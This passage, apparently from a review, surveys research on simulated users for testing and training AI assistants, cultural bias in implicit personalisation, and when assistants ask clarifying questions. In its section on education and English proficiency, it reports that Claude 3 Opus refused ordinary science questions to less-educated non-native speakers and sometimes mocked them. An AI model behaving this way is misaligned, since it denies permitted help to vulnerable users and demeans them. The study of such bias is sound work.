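The study in four countries tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, which succeeded with 63.6% of real participants. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. It was lower with four models trained specially to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the instructions. Overall success with simulated users was therefore too high in Zhou and colleagues' study but about right for one group in the four-country study, so a developer can't correct for simulation by subtracting a fixed number of points.

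Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the assistant had done what they wanted. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-Bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those scored as successes. Participants can miss a mistake in the database, so their judgments weren't necessarily right. But a success rate of 39.4% for AAVE speakers doesn't mean that they were dissatisfied with the other 60.6% of their conversations.

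A simulated user can also become more convincing without giving more accurate results. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several kinds of simulated user with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer without a persona, the assistant's success rate was 9 points away from its rate with people. PPol, a method that generates realistic personas, produced the conversations that an AI judge found hardest to tell from human ones, but the assistant's success rate with PPol was 22 points away from its rate with people.

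Kantharuban and Mueller explain that a persona can change how cooperative the customer is, and therefore how hard the task is. Their own method derives instructions about behaviour and style from real conversations. It beat the plain simulated user when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer (12 points off instead of 21), tied with it on GPT-5.4 Mini, and did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, so the best method for one model may be a bad choice for another.

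### When a detailed profile helps

Detailed profiles have done best in a different kind of test. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants. The workers got help with either a maths problem or a document, such as an email negotiating a salary, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o then played the same users, and another version of it rated the assistants. In the basic setup, the simulated user had only the maths problem or the background to the document. In other setups, it also had a profile of the person, which could include what they understood, what kind of document they wanted, and how they wrote. The profiles made the simulated messages much more like real ones. In maths tutoring, the average message length fell from about 90 words to 24 with the most effective profile, compared with 16 for real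 users.

Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels, or for each of three types of document, which gave 27 averages per task. They compared these averages using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank everything in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The best profile raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

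The best profile for tutoring described only how the person interacts, such as how long their messages are and how they respond to feedback. For documents, the full profile worked best. Adding more information made GPT-4o less likely to follow each instruction about interaction style.

A model wrote each of these profiles from the same conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. A developer would rarely have that conversation, and the results don't show how well a profile would predict the same person's next one. Correlations for single conversations also stayed low, rising from 0.27 to 0.36 for tutoring and from 0.31 to 0.33 for documents. People are hard to predict in a single conversation. Even when two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases.

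Ranking the nine assistants as maths tutors didn't require the profile. The correlation was 0.97 without it and 0.88 with the profile that had done best on the 27 averages.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a large calibration gap, since an error that affects every assistant's score equally leaves their ranking intact. A developer can't use the ranking alone to decide whether an assistant is good enough to launch in Lagos. These studies also don't show whether a simulated user would pick the best assistant for each group of people. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one assistant across their four countries. Dou and colleagues tested nine, but recruited only in the United States, Britain and Australia.

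### Customers with their own language and money

The participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria all wrote in English, and cultural norms have little chance to affect how someone returns a desk lamp. Seshadri and colleagues expect that individual style and culture might show more in longer conversations, such as those about health. They studied age only in the United States, so it's unclear whether older people elsewhere have the same difficulties as older AAVE speakers.

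The people who played shop and airline customers were also following a script, so, like the simulated users, they couldn't decline the goal they were given. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* avoids this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

In the study, a language model wrote the customer's next message at several points in a conversation, based on everything said so far and a description of the customer's family. Another model classified the real and simulated messages. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was weighing up the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Simulated messages matched real ones much more closely for customers who did pay.

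Telling the model that customers may be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced the average error to about a fifth, but largely by making the eventual buyers too reluctant. The difference between the errors for buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Some difference is unavoidable because the model couldn't know who would eventually pay, so even the best possible prediction would make non-buyers a little too keen and buyers a little too reluctant. With the original prompt, though, the simulated buyers were also slightly too keen.

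## Training assistants on simulated users

An assistant adapts to the simulated user it trains on, so its habits depend on how the developer built that user. One experiment tested how much this matters by having 283 people compare assistants trained on different simulated users.

### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version of the loop. The simulated user has a goal, such as making a text more concise. It exchanges messages with the assistant for up to five turns and can end the conversation sooner. Two language models then rate from 0 to 10 how well the assistant served the goal. They can see the goal, but the assistant sees only the conversation, so it has to ask what the user wants or infer it.

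A reinforcement learning method called GRPO uses the scores to train the assistant. It runs five conversations from the same starting point and compares their scores. If five conversations about the team dinner score 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 6, so training makes the assistant's replies in the last two more likely and its replies in the other three less likely. A full run took about 100,000 simulated conversations. Dou and colleagues paid at least $5 for each human conversation, so the same run with people would have cost at least $500,000.

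The assistant practises only on the behaviour that the simulator produces. Suppose it needs three facts to book the dinner: the budget, the guests' diets and the part of town. If the simulated user has a 98% chance of answering each question, it will answer all three in one message 94% of the time (0.98³). Training may well teach the assistant to ask everything at once, which leaves more turns for the booking. But if a real person has a 70% chance of answering each question, they will answer all three only 34% of the time (0.7³). In the other two-thirds of conversations, at least one fact is missing, and the assistant has had almost no practice at noticing that.

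### Role-players and models of real users

The usual simulated user is a post-trained model prompted to play a role, and it needs no human data. The prompt can include human weaknesses. Suh and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.

The alternative is to fine-tune a model on what real users typed. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM this way in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published.

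Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to write the user's side of these conversations. A conversation with three user messages gave four training examples, one for each message and one for the decision to stop. Each example also included a short summary of the user's goal, written by GPT-4o, because a simulator with no goal is hard to steer towards a particular task. The summary left out the details because a simulator given every detail tends to repeat them. Like Kang, they found that a base model was a better starting point than a post-trained one.

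The table compares UserLM with GPT-4o playing a user.

| | GPT-4o as role-player | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| AI detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1 score out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |

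For the third row, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually gave an answer. A warehouse worker simulated this way might ask about the local rule on tips and then explain the rule to the assistant.

GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6% of a set of maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they had no human success rate on these tasks to compare it with. UserLM mentioned about 76% of the information in the goal, while GPT-4o as the user mentioned about 85%. UserLM also often added demands, such as a name for the program. Real users leave out information and add demands too, but perhaps less often than a model that has trouble following instructions, as the models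 Zhou and colleagues tested did.

### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh and colleagues compared user simulators by how good an assistant each one produces, rather than by how realistic each one looks. They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judges and the same method, and changed only the simulated user. All the simulators ran on Qwen2.5-14B, and one was fine-tuned on WildChat. The other three were role-players. One wrote all its own messages, one began with a real user's first message, and one also received a persona.

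The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that Zhao and colleagues had kept out of the public WildChat data. The assistant writes the next reply, and language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. Ties count as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means neither assistant did better.

| How the assistant was trained | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
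|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player, real first message and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single replies to real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The personas closed only a small part of the gap. They described behavior such as impatience, typing errors and wandering off the subject, but not a user's country, religion or budget. The experiment therefore can't show what cultural personas would add.

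For the version in the last row, Suh and colleagues trained the assistant on real WildChat conversations, having it write one reply at a time and scoring each reply. It tied on WildBench with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator. Training on single replies has an advantage there because WildBench also tests single replies to existing conversations, and the simulator-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 in simulated conversations of several turns. But a developer who already has real conversations may gain little by using them to build a simulated user.

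For the second test, 283 people recruited through Prolific wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two assistants. They saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

- The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time against the untrained one (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).
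- It won 57.3% of the time against the one trained on the basic role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).
- The one trained on the basic role-player won 50.6% of the time against the untrained one (46.5% to 54.9%), which is no detectable improvement.

This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulated user affects what people think of the assistant. However, the participants never tried the assistants trained on the stronger role-players, so the claim that personas don't close the gap with the fine-tuned simulator depends on AI judges. The basic role-player also lacked the real first messages that the fine-tuned simulator had, and those messages accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the two on WildBench.

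The tasks probably favoured the fine-tuned simulator as well. On WildBench, its advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was too small to distinguish from chance in maths and programming. People who liked the assistant trained with it often called the writing personal or natural, and those who didn't sometimes found it too long. The assistant was also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might learn less from either kind of simulated user.

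### Habits that work on only one kind of user

Suh and colleagues also paired the finished assistants with simulated users they hadn't trained on. The same judges scored these conversations, this time out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on the basic role-player | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
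| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second simulator, fine-tuned on other WildChat conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training the assistant with the role-player raised its score by 20 points when it was tested with the role-player, by only 12 with the simulators that had learned from real users, and not at all with people. Some of the 12 points may reflect the judges' preferences rather than users' needs, since the same judges supplied the rewards during training.

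An assistant trained on a role-player also fell further behind at each turn when the fine-tuned simulator was the user, even if the role-player had started from real first messages. The gap stayed about the same when the role-player was the user, so testing with the same simulated user as in training would not have revealed the problem.

Using a larger model as the role-player did not clearly improve the resulting assistant. When Qwen3-32B ran the version with personas, the assistant met 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, up from 57.7%, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers enlarged the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 and then 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the figure rose from 60.7% to 61.5% and then 64.8%, though only the last increase was clearly more than noise. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently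 without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns the real messages better. They tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, so the best current models may play users better.

### A shop assistant designed to annoy people

An assistant keeps changing during training, so a simulator that learned from conversations with one version soon has to respond to one that behaves differently. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) devised a test of this in *ConvApparel*, a Google study. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with AI assistants, in 4,146 conversations. A fifth of the tasks went to an assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue badly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. The bad assistant raised average frustration from 0.06 to 0.16 and lowered satisfaction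 from 0.38 to 0.23.

Meshi and colleagues check a simulator's realism in three ways. They compare simulated and human conversations on statistics such as message length and how often users reject a suggestion. They train a classifier to tell the two apart. They also build a simulator only from conversations with a good assistant and observe how it reacts to a bad one.

A prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. Two simulators that used human conversations, one through fine-tuning and the other through examples in its prompt, became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. This suggests that they had learned something about how shoppers react, beyond how satisfied shoppers talk. However, the study tested only one kind of bad assistant, and the ratings of the simulated users' feelings came from a language model that tends to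 exaggerate such differences.

The classifier still detected every type of simulator. It was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler program that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. However, a classifier trained only on prompted simulations labeled nearly all the fine-tuned ones as human. A high score for human-likeness may therefore mean only that the classifier was not trained on that kind of simulation.

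Realism of this sort matters for training only if it makes the assistant better. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in an article also titled *ConvApparel*, say it is an open question how much realism training needs. Suh and colleagues partly answer it. They found that simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages matched real ones in meaning and length and they stopped at the right time. Matching people's use of capital letters or average word length made no visible difference.

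### Searching for realistic behaviour

Fine-tuned simulators are harder to control and struggle with long instructions, such as those for a simulated airline customer. Persona Policies (PPol), described in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026), keeps the role-player and searches for better instructions about how to behave. It starts with a program that writes several personas for the same task, switching traits such as terseness or scepticism on or off while keeping the customer's goal and facts the same. The simulated customers talk to an assistant, a scoring system compares them with real people, and a language model rewrites the program. The cycle then repeats.

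Part of the score is a classifier's estimate of how human each conversation looks, based on 19 features such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. The rest is coverage, which rewards personas for being as varied as people. Treat each conversation as a point whose position depends on the 19 features. Let $a$ be the average distance from a real conversation to the nearest simulated one, $b$ the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and $d$ the average distance between two real ones. Then

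$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{a + b}{2d},$$

with 0 as the minimum. If $a$ is 3, $b$ is 2 and $d$ is 5, coverage is 0.5. Ten copies of one realistic customer would have a small $b$ but a large $a$, because many real people would have no simulated customer near them. The coverage term also guards against the weakness that Meshi and colleagues found, since personas that fool the classifier by behaving oddly end up far from any real person.

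Human raters took PPol's simulated customers for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as they did standard simulated customers. Training an assistant on PPol's customers instead of standard ones raised its success with difficult, unfamiliar behaviour by 17%. Kantharuban and Mueller found that PPol can poorly predict an assistant's success rate with real people. It may still be useful for training, because practice with difficult customers can help even if the simulation includes too many of them.

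Zhou and colleagues recruited their real participants in the United States, so coverage rewards behaviour that is common among Americans. A persona that behaved exactly like a customer in Lagos would lose points wherever that customer differs from the American participants.

### Simulated users that rate each reply

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had the simulated user also judge the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes down what the user privately thinks of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the assistant followed the instruction. The assistant doesn't see these notes, but its training can use the ratings as rewards.

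It is useful to ask users for their own view because others can misjudge how satisfied they are. In ConvApparel, a language model's satisfaction ratings barely correlated with the satisfaction shoppers reported (0.17), and ratings from other people who read the same conversations did no better (0.16). The model's ratings correlated much more closely with those readers' ratings (0.58).

WildChat doesn't include users' private thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them for the training data after reading the conversations. The simulator therefore learned Gemini's interpretation of what each user felt. Gemini labelled only 14% of the users' reactions as criticism and 1% as praise, and for the rest it had little evidence of how the user felt. A user who is too polite or too unsure of their English to complain may look content.

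The ratings nevertheless contain some information about real people. On the human conversations from *SimulatorArena*, the new simulators' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-players of the same sizes.

The clearest benefit for training was that using the simulator's own ratings instead of a separate judge cut the computation by 55%. The resulting assistant met 41.4% of WildBench's requirements, up from 28.8% before training. However, the same assistant reached 39.8% when trained with a role-player and a separate judge, and 40.5% when trained with a role-player that supplied its own ratings. The differences between the three methods are hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

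The differences are also much smaller than in the earlier experiment. When Suh and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 5.1 points higher with a fine-tuned simulator than with a role-player that began with real messages. The equivalent difference in the experiment by Naous and colleagues was 0.8 points. Their simulators had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, which may explain part of the difference. Naous and colleagues did not have people compare the trained assistants, so the user study by Suh and colleagues remains the main evidence for fine-tuning.

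### Whose conversations the simulators learn from

A fine-tuned simulator can only imitate the people in its data. In WildChat, the United States accounts for 21.6% of users' internet addresses, Russia for 15.6% and China for 10.0%. Hong Kong, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and Canada bring the total to about two-thirds. None of these nine places is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. English makes up 53% of the messages, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%.

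The developers of all three WildChat simulators then kept only the English conversations. This reduced Suh and colleagues' dataset from 826,319 conversations to 474,405, and removing those whose opening contained a very common phrase left 301,396. UserLM's data still come from 192 countries, but an English-only filter keeps a Nigerian who writes in English and drops a Russian who writes in Russian. It would also drop the warehouse worker's conversations in their first language, in which they could probably explain a money problem most clearly.

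Zhao and colleagues offered their chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, so they think most of its users worked in or around information technology. Links on Reddit brought in other users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that a free service that required no account may also have attracted people who had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. WildChat might therefore include more people like the warehouse worker than one would expect. Nobody can check this, because the data record a user's country and state but not their income, age, education or religion.

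The conversations date from April 2023 to April 2024, and about three-quarters of them were with GPT-3.5. People may ask for different things now that assistants can do more. The second simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment was trained on a larger, newer release, WildChat-4.8M, and it still favoured the assistant trained on the original data. The newer release also includes traffic that isn't really conversation, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) avoids most of it by using only the part from before September 2024.

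A developer could use WildChat's country labels to build or test simulators for particular places. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, found 37,845 Australian conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues propose UserLM as a starting point for simulators of smaller groups, such as non-native speakers in the Middle East, who may phrase requests differently from Americans. But a country with 0.1% of WildChat would have only about a thousand conversations before any filtering.

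Kang's method needs no transcripts from the group. A base model writes a life story in the first person, and the simulator then answers as the narrator. These personas matched American survey answers better than other kinds did, including for under-represented groups. Because a model invents the stories, they may still misportray the group.

### Does the benefit reach users of different cultures?

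On WildBench, one of the largest improvements from the fine-tuned simulator was on requirements that Suh and colleagues group under "Neutrality & Cultural Sensitivity". This improvement may be mostly in tone and balance, because the two example requirements they give have little to do with users' cultures. One is that the reply be polite and professional towards a confused user, and the other is that an analysis give both good and bad sides of a company's culture.

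Suh and colleagues trained and tested only in English, and they do not report their participants' choices by country or culture. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues tested their assistants only on an English benchmark. Fine-tuning on *CultureConverse* dialogues was tested separately in English and local languages and produced small gains in both, but an AI judge gave the scores.

To measure the benefit properly, researchers would have to repeat the user study in several countries, preferably in people's own languages, and with more participants than the original. With about 90 people per comparison, the win rate had a margin of error of about 3.8 points. With that many people in each of two countries, the margin for the difference between them would be about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2). If training on WildChat gave Americans a win rate of 58% and Kenyans one of 54%, a study of that size would probably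 miss the difference.

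## When an assistant should infer a user's background and when it should ask

Suppose the warehouse worker types, "need place for dinner friday, 8 people, everybody pay his own". The worker hasn't mentioned income or immigration, but an assistant could guess at both and leave out expensive restaurants without saying so. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term implicit personalisation for when a model infers a user's background from cues in the request and tailors its answer to the inference. In a simulation, a wrong prediction spoils a test result, but here it changes the answer a real person gets, and that person may never find out that the assistant guessed.

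Researchers test whether a model serves some users worse than others by sending it the same request several times, changing only a cue to who is asking, and comparing the answers. Some differences may be appropriate, since a child who asks for films should probably get different ones from an adult. The clearest evidence of unequal quality comes from questions that have the same right answer whoever asks, such as science questions. On matters of taste, an audit can show that the answers differ, but not that anybody is worse off, because the changed cue doesn't describe a real user.

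### A name in the assistant's memory

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name affects the answers. They worked at OpenAI, so they could replay the opening messages of real chats to six of its models under names typical of men and women and of four racial groups. A language model then compared the answers.

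Answer quality, including accuracy and clarity, didn't differ significantly by gender or race. The grading model found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to random English requests. Story-writing requests had the highest rate, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the other models. The models showed roughly 3 to 12 times as much of this bias before reinforcement learning. Post-training seems to have made models fairer to users, although it makes them worse at simulating varied people.

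Some differences also depended on the exact wording of the request. When a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, the user's name affected which meaning ChatGPT chose. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

These results are reassuring about names, at least for the models of 2024. But a name is a weak cue, and swapping it doesn't change the user's spelling, style or choice of topic. The grader's judgements also matched people's less closely on race than on gender. One racial difference it flagged was that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, which could be a stereotype or a good suggestion, depending on the person.

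### Education and command of English

Stronger cues have produced worse results. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some from science exams and others about common misconceptions. They put a short biography before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

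On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when the prompt had no biography. On the science questions, Claude did worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops could have been due to chance. Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, only Claude's accuracy differed clearly by country, and it was lower for Iranians.

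Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography of the user. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other people, so these refusals can't count as useful adaptation. A user with little schooling may need the same facts explained more simply.

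These effects may differ in size in ordinary use. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are exaggerated. Few people tell an assistant their life story before asking a science question, and all three models tested are now old.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the wording of the request instead. They had a model translate writing tasks that real users had typed in Chinese into English, each at several skill levels, from 1 to 4, in areas such as vocabulary, organisation and spelling. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models, and another model scored the responses out of 5.

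Each extra point of skill in the request raised the score by 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the aspect. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Going from the lowest level to the highest on the most influential aspect would therefore add about 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), as much as using a model a hundred times as large.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. One aspect was how fully the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives any assistant less to work with. That excuse doesn't cover spelling and punctuation, which also made a difference. The models rarely copied the user's mistakes, but they did tend to match weak organisation and vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is poor presumably doesn't want the email to match. (The scores are rough, since the judge's correlation with human ratings was only 0.55.)

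### Guesses from food and hobbies

Neither of those studies required the model to guess who the user was. Poole-Dayan and colleagues stated the traits outright, and a clumsy request might lower the quality of an answer even if the model infers nothing about the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested for that inference in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice over six rounds and mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that Americans associate with a particular group. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers, to detect which group the model had associated with the user.

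The probe indicated that Gemma 2 9B treated the user as Asian 7.4% of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian interests, such as miso soup. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%. Most real users would mention fewer than six stereotypes in a row, so the rates in ordinary conversations are probably lower.

When the simulated user asked outright about their race or another trait, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so asking would rarely have revealed the guess. But when the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

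Stating their gender didn't always help users either. In some conversations, the user did so and then mentioned hobbies associated with another gender, as when a man said he liked clothing design. According to the probe, Llama had the user's gender wrong in up to 38.6% of these cases.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how such cues affect film recommendations. They used 50 sets of dialogues, matched on topic but with different cues, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. Cues that suggested a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but cues that suggested a White user changed none of them. The models' default recommendations may already suit a user they infer to be White, though the experiment didn't test this.

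Of the two reliable effects, only the one for age is justified. Age limits which films are suitable, so guessing that the user is a child protects the child, and an adult who gets a family film by mistake loses little. Race doesn't affect which films are suitable, and a Black user who mentions Kwanzaa and then asks for five films has given no sign of wanting them to be about Black people.

### The price of a wrong guess

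An assistant that isn't sure can ask. Suppose that recent immigrants who are planning a group dinner want either a cheap place that takes no deposit (A) or a smarter restaurant (B). Booking the wrong one costs the user 10 units of trouble, and answering a question costs 1. If a share $p$ of the group wants A, booking A without asking costs $10(1-p)$ on average, so guessing is better only when

$$10(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.9.$$

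Suppose 70% of a group want the cheap place, a wrong guess carries a loss of 10, and asking carries a loss of 1. Guessing the cheap place then has an expected loss of 3, so the assistant should ask. But if its developer relies on a simulator that exaggerates how alike the group's members are and produces a figure of 95%, the expected loss from guessing appears to be 0.5. The assistant then books the cheap place without asking, although the true expected loss is still 3.

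Among 100 such users, the total loss would be 100 if the assistant asked everybody and 300 if it guessed. With guessing, the 70 who want A each avoid a loss of 1, but the 30 who want B lose 10 instead of 1. The users who get the wrong booking all differ from most of their group, and because of over-determination, the assistant doesn't ask the question that would have prevented the mistake. Testing the assistant on the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem, because 95% of the simulated users would be content with the booking.

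Exaggeration on this scale is realistic, since the typical gap between simulated groups in Chen and colleagues' surveys was more than twice the real one. The opposite error does less harm. If 95% really want A and the simulator reports 70%, the assistant asks an unnecessary question, for a penalty of 1 instead of 0.5. With these penalties, a developer who doubts the simulator should lean towards asking.

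The answer changes if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the user can switch restaurants with a loss of only 2. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.6 (0.3 × 2), so the assistant should guess even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. This works only if users report the mistake. If half of those with the wrong booking say nothing and keep it, the expected loss rises to 1.8 (0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10)), and asking is better again. Users who are shy or unsure of their English may be the least likely to complain.

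Asking also helps only if the question is likely to bring out what the assistant needs to know. If a share $r$ of questions does so, the expected penalty for asking is $1 + 3(1-r)$, which is less than the 3 for guessing only when $r$ is above a third. At the 24% that Li and colleagues found in PersonaCUABench, the penalty for asking would be 3.28, slightly more than for guessing.

### How often assistants ask

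Most evidence suggests that models ask too few questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions from ten existing tests, covering subjects from mathematics to medicine and social situations. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as wanting plain language or reassurance. The researchers told the models to find out these preferences and allowed them five turns, but the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average.

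The benchmark gives a score of 0 if the answer suited the user no better than one written with no attempt to personalise it, and 100 if it suited them as well as if the model had known their preferences from the start. Of the 210 combinations of model and test, 61 (29%) scored below 0. The highest score was 40.3, so asking never provided half of the possible benefit.

Models that asked more tended to do better, but making them ask more didn't always help. When the researchers fixed the number of questions a model asked, asking more improved the fit on social topics but worsened it on mathematics and science. Personalising also made the models less accurate. They got 65.2% of answers right without personalising, 61.8% when they knew the user's preferences in advance, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two-thirds of the loss therefore came from adapting the answer and one-third from the questioning.

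All 21 models are now old, and these preferences concern only how an answer reads. A preference for plain language is easier to satisfy than a spending limit of $20 per person, and getting it wrong matters less. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) finds large differences between models on long office tasks when they have no instruction to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions, and Gemini 3 Flash asked none. Most first questions came between a quarter and half of the way through, after the agent had done much work based on its own interpretation.

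More reasoning alone doesn't seem to help an assistant decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they put more effort into a request. Their own method, REVOIR, makes the assistant do a calculation like the one about restaurants. The assistant lists what the user might mean, weights each possibility, simulates the answer to a question under each one, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

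On planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR also did better than asking every time. When users could easily correct the assistant, it often acted first, consistent with its calculation. However, the users were simulated, and a language model supplied the weights. If the model gives too much weight to the possibility that a recent immigrant wants the cheap place, REVOIR will calculate, correctly from those weights, that asking isn't worthwhile.

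Training can go wrong in the same way. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that tests clarifying questions on synthetic users and rewards those that lead to a more accurate final answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that this works because the synthetic users mean different things by the same words. If nearly all of them meant the same thing, a question would rarely improve the answer, and the model would learn not to ask.

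Some training now rewards the decision to ask as well as the quality of the question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), removing an extra reward for that decision made the model ask less, and its attempts to ask failed about twice as often. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then answered it itself.

### What questions do to the user

Even good questions have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, drawn from a set of six. One of the six was a group dinner with a budget per person and separate payments. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before it answered. Every participant received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement, for example by recommending a two-week wait to someone with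 a one-week deadline.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked its answers less. They more often missed mistakes on subjects it had asked about, accepting 60% of those answers compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. The higher acceptance was partly justified, because the answers did follow the preferences people had given. But the requirements that the answers broke were equally serious in both groups.

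This adds to the penalty for asking a question. If an unnoticed mistake carries a penalty of 10, as a wrong booking did above, and two in three answers contain one, the 13-point increase in acceptance adds about 0.87 per question-and-answer session (0.67 × 0.13 × 10), which nearly doubles the original penalty of 1. If only one answer in ten contains such a mistake, the increase adds 0.13. Asking about preferences is therefore safest when the assistant already handles constraints reliably.

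### Cues, statements and visible profiles

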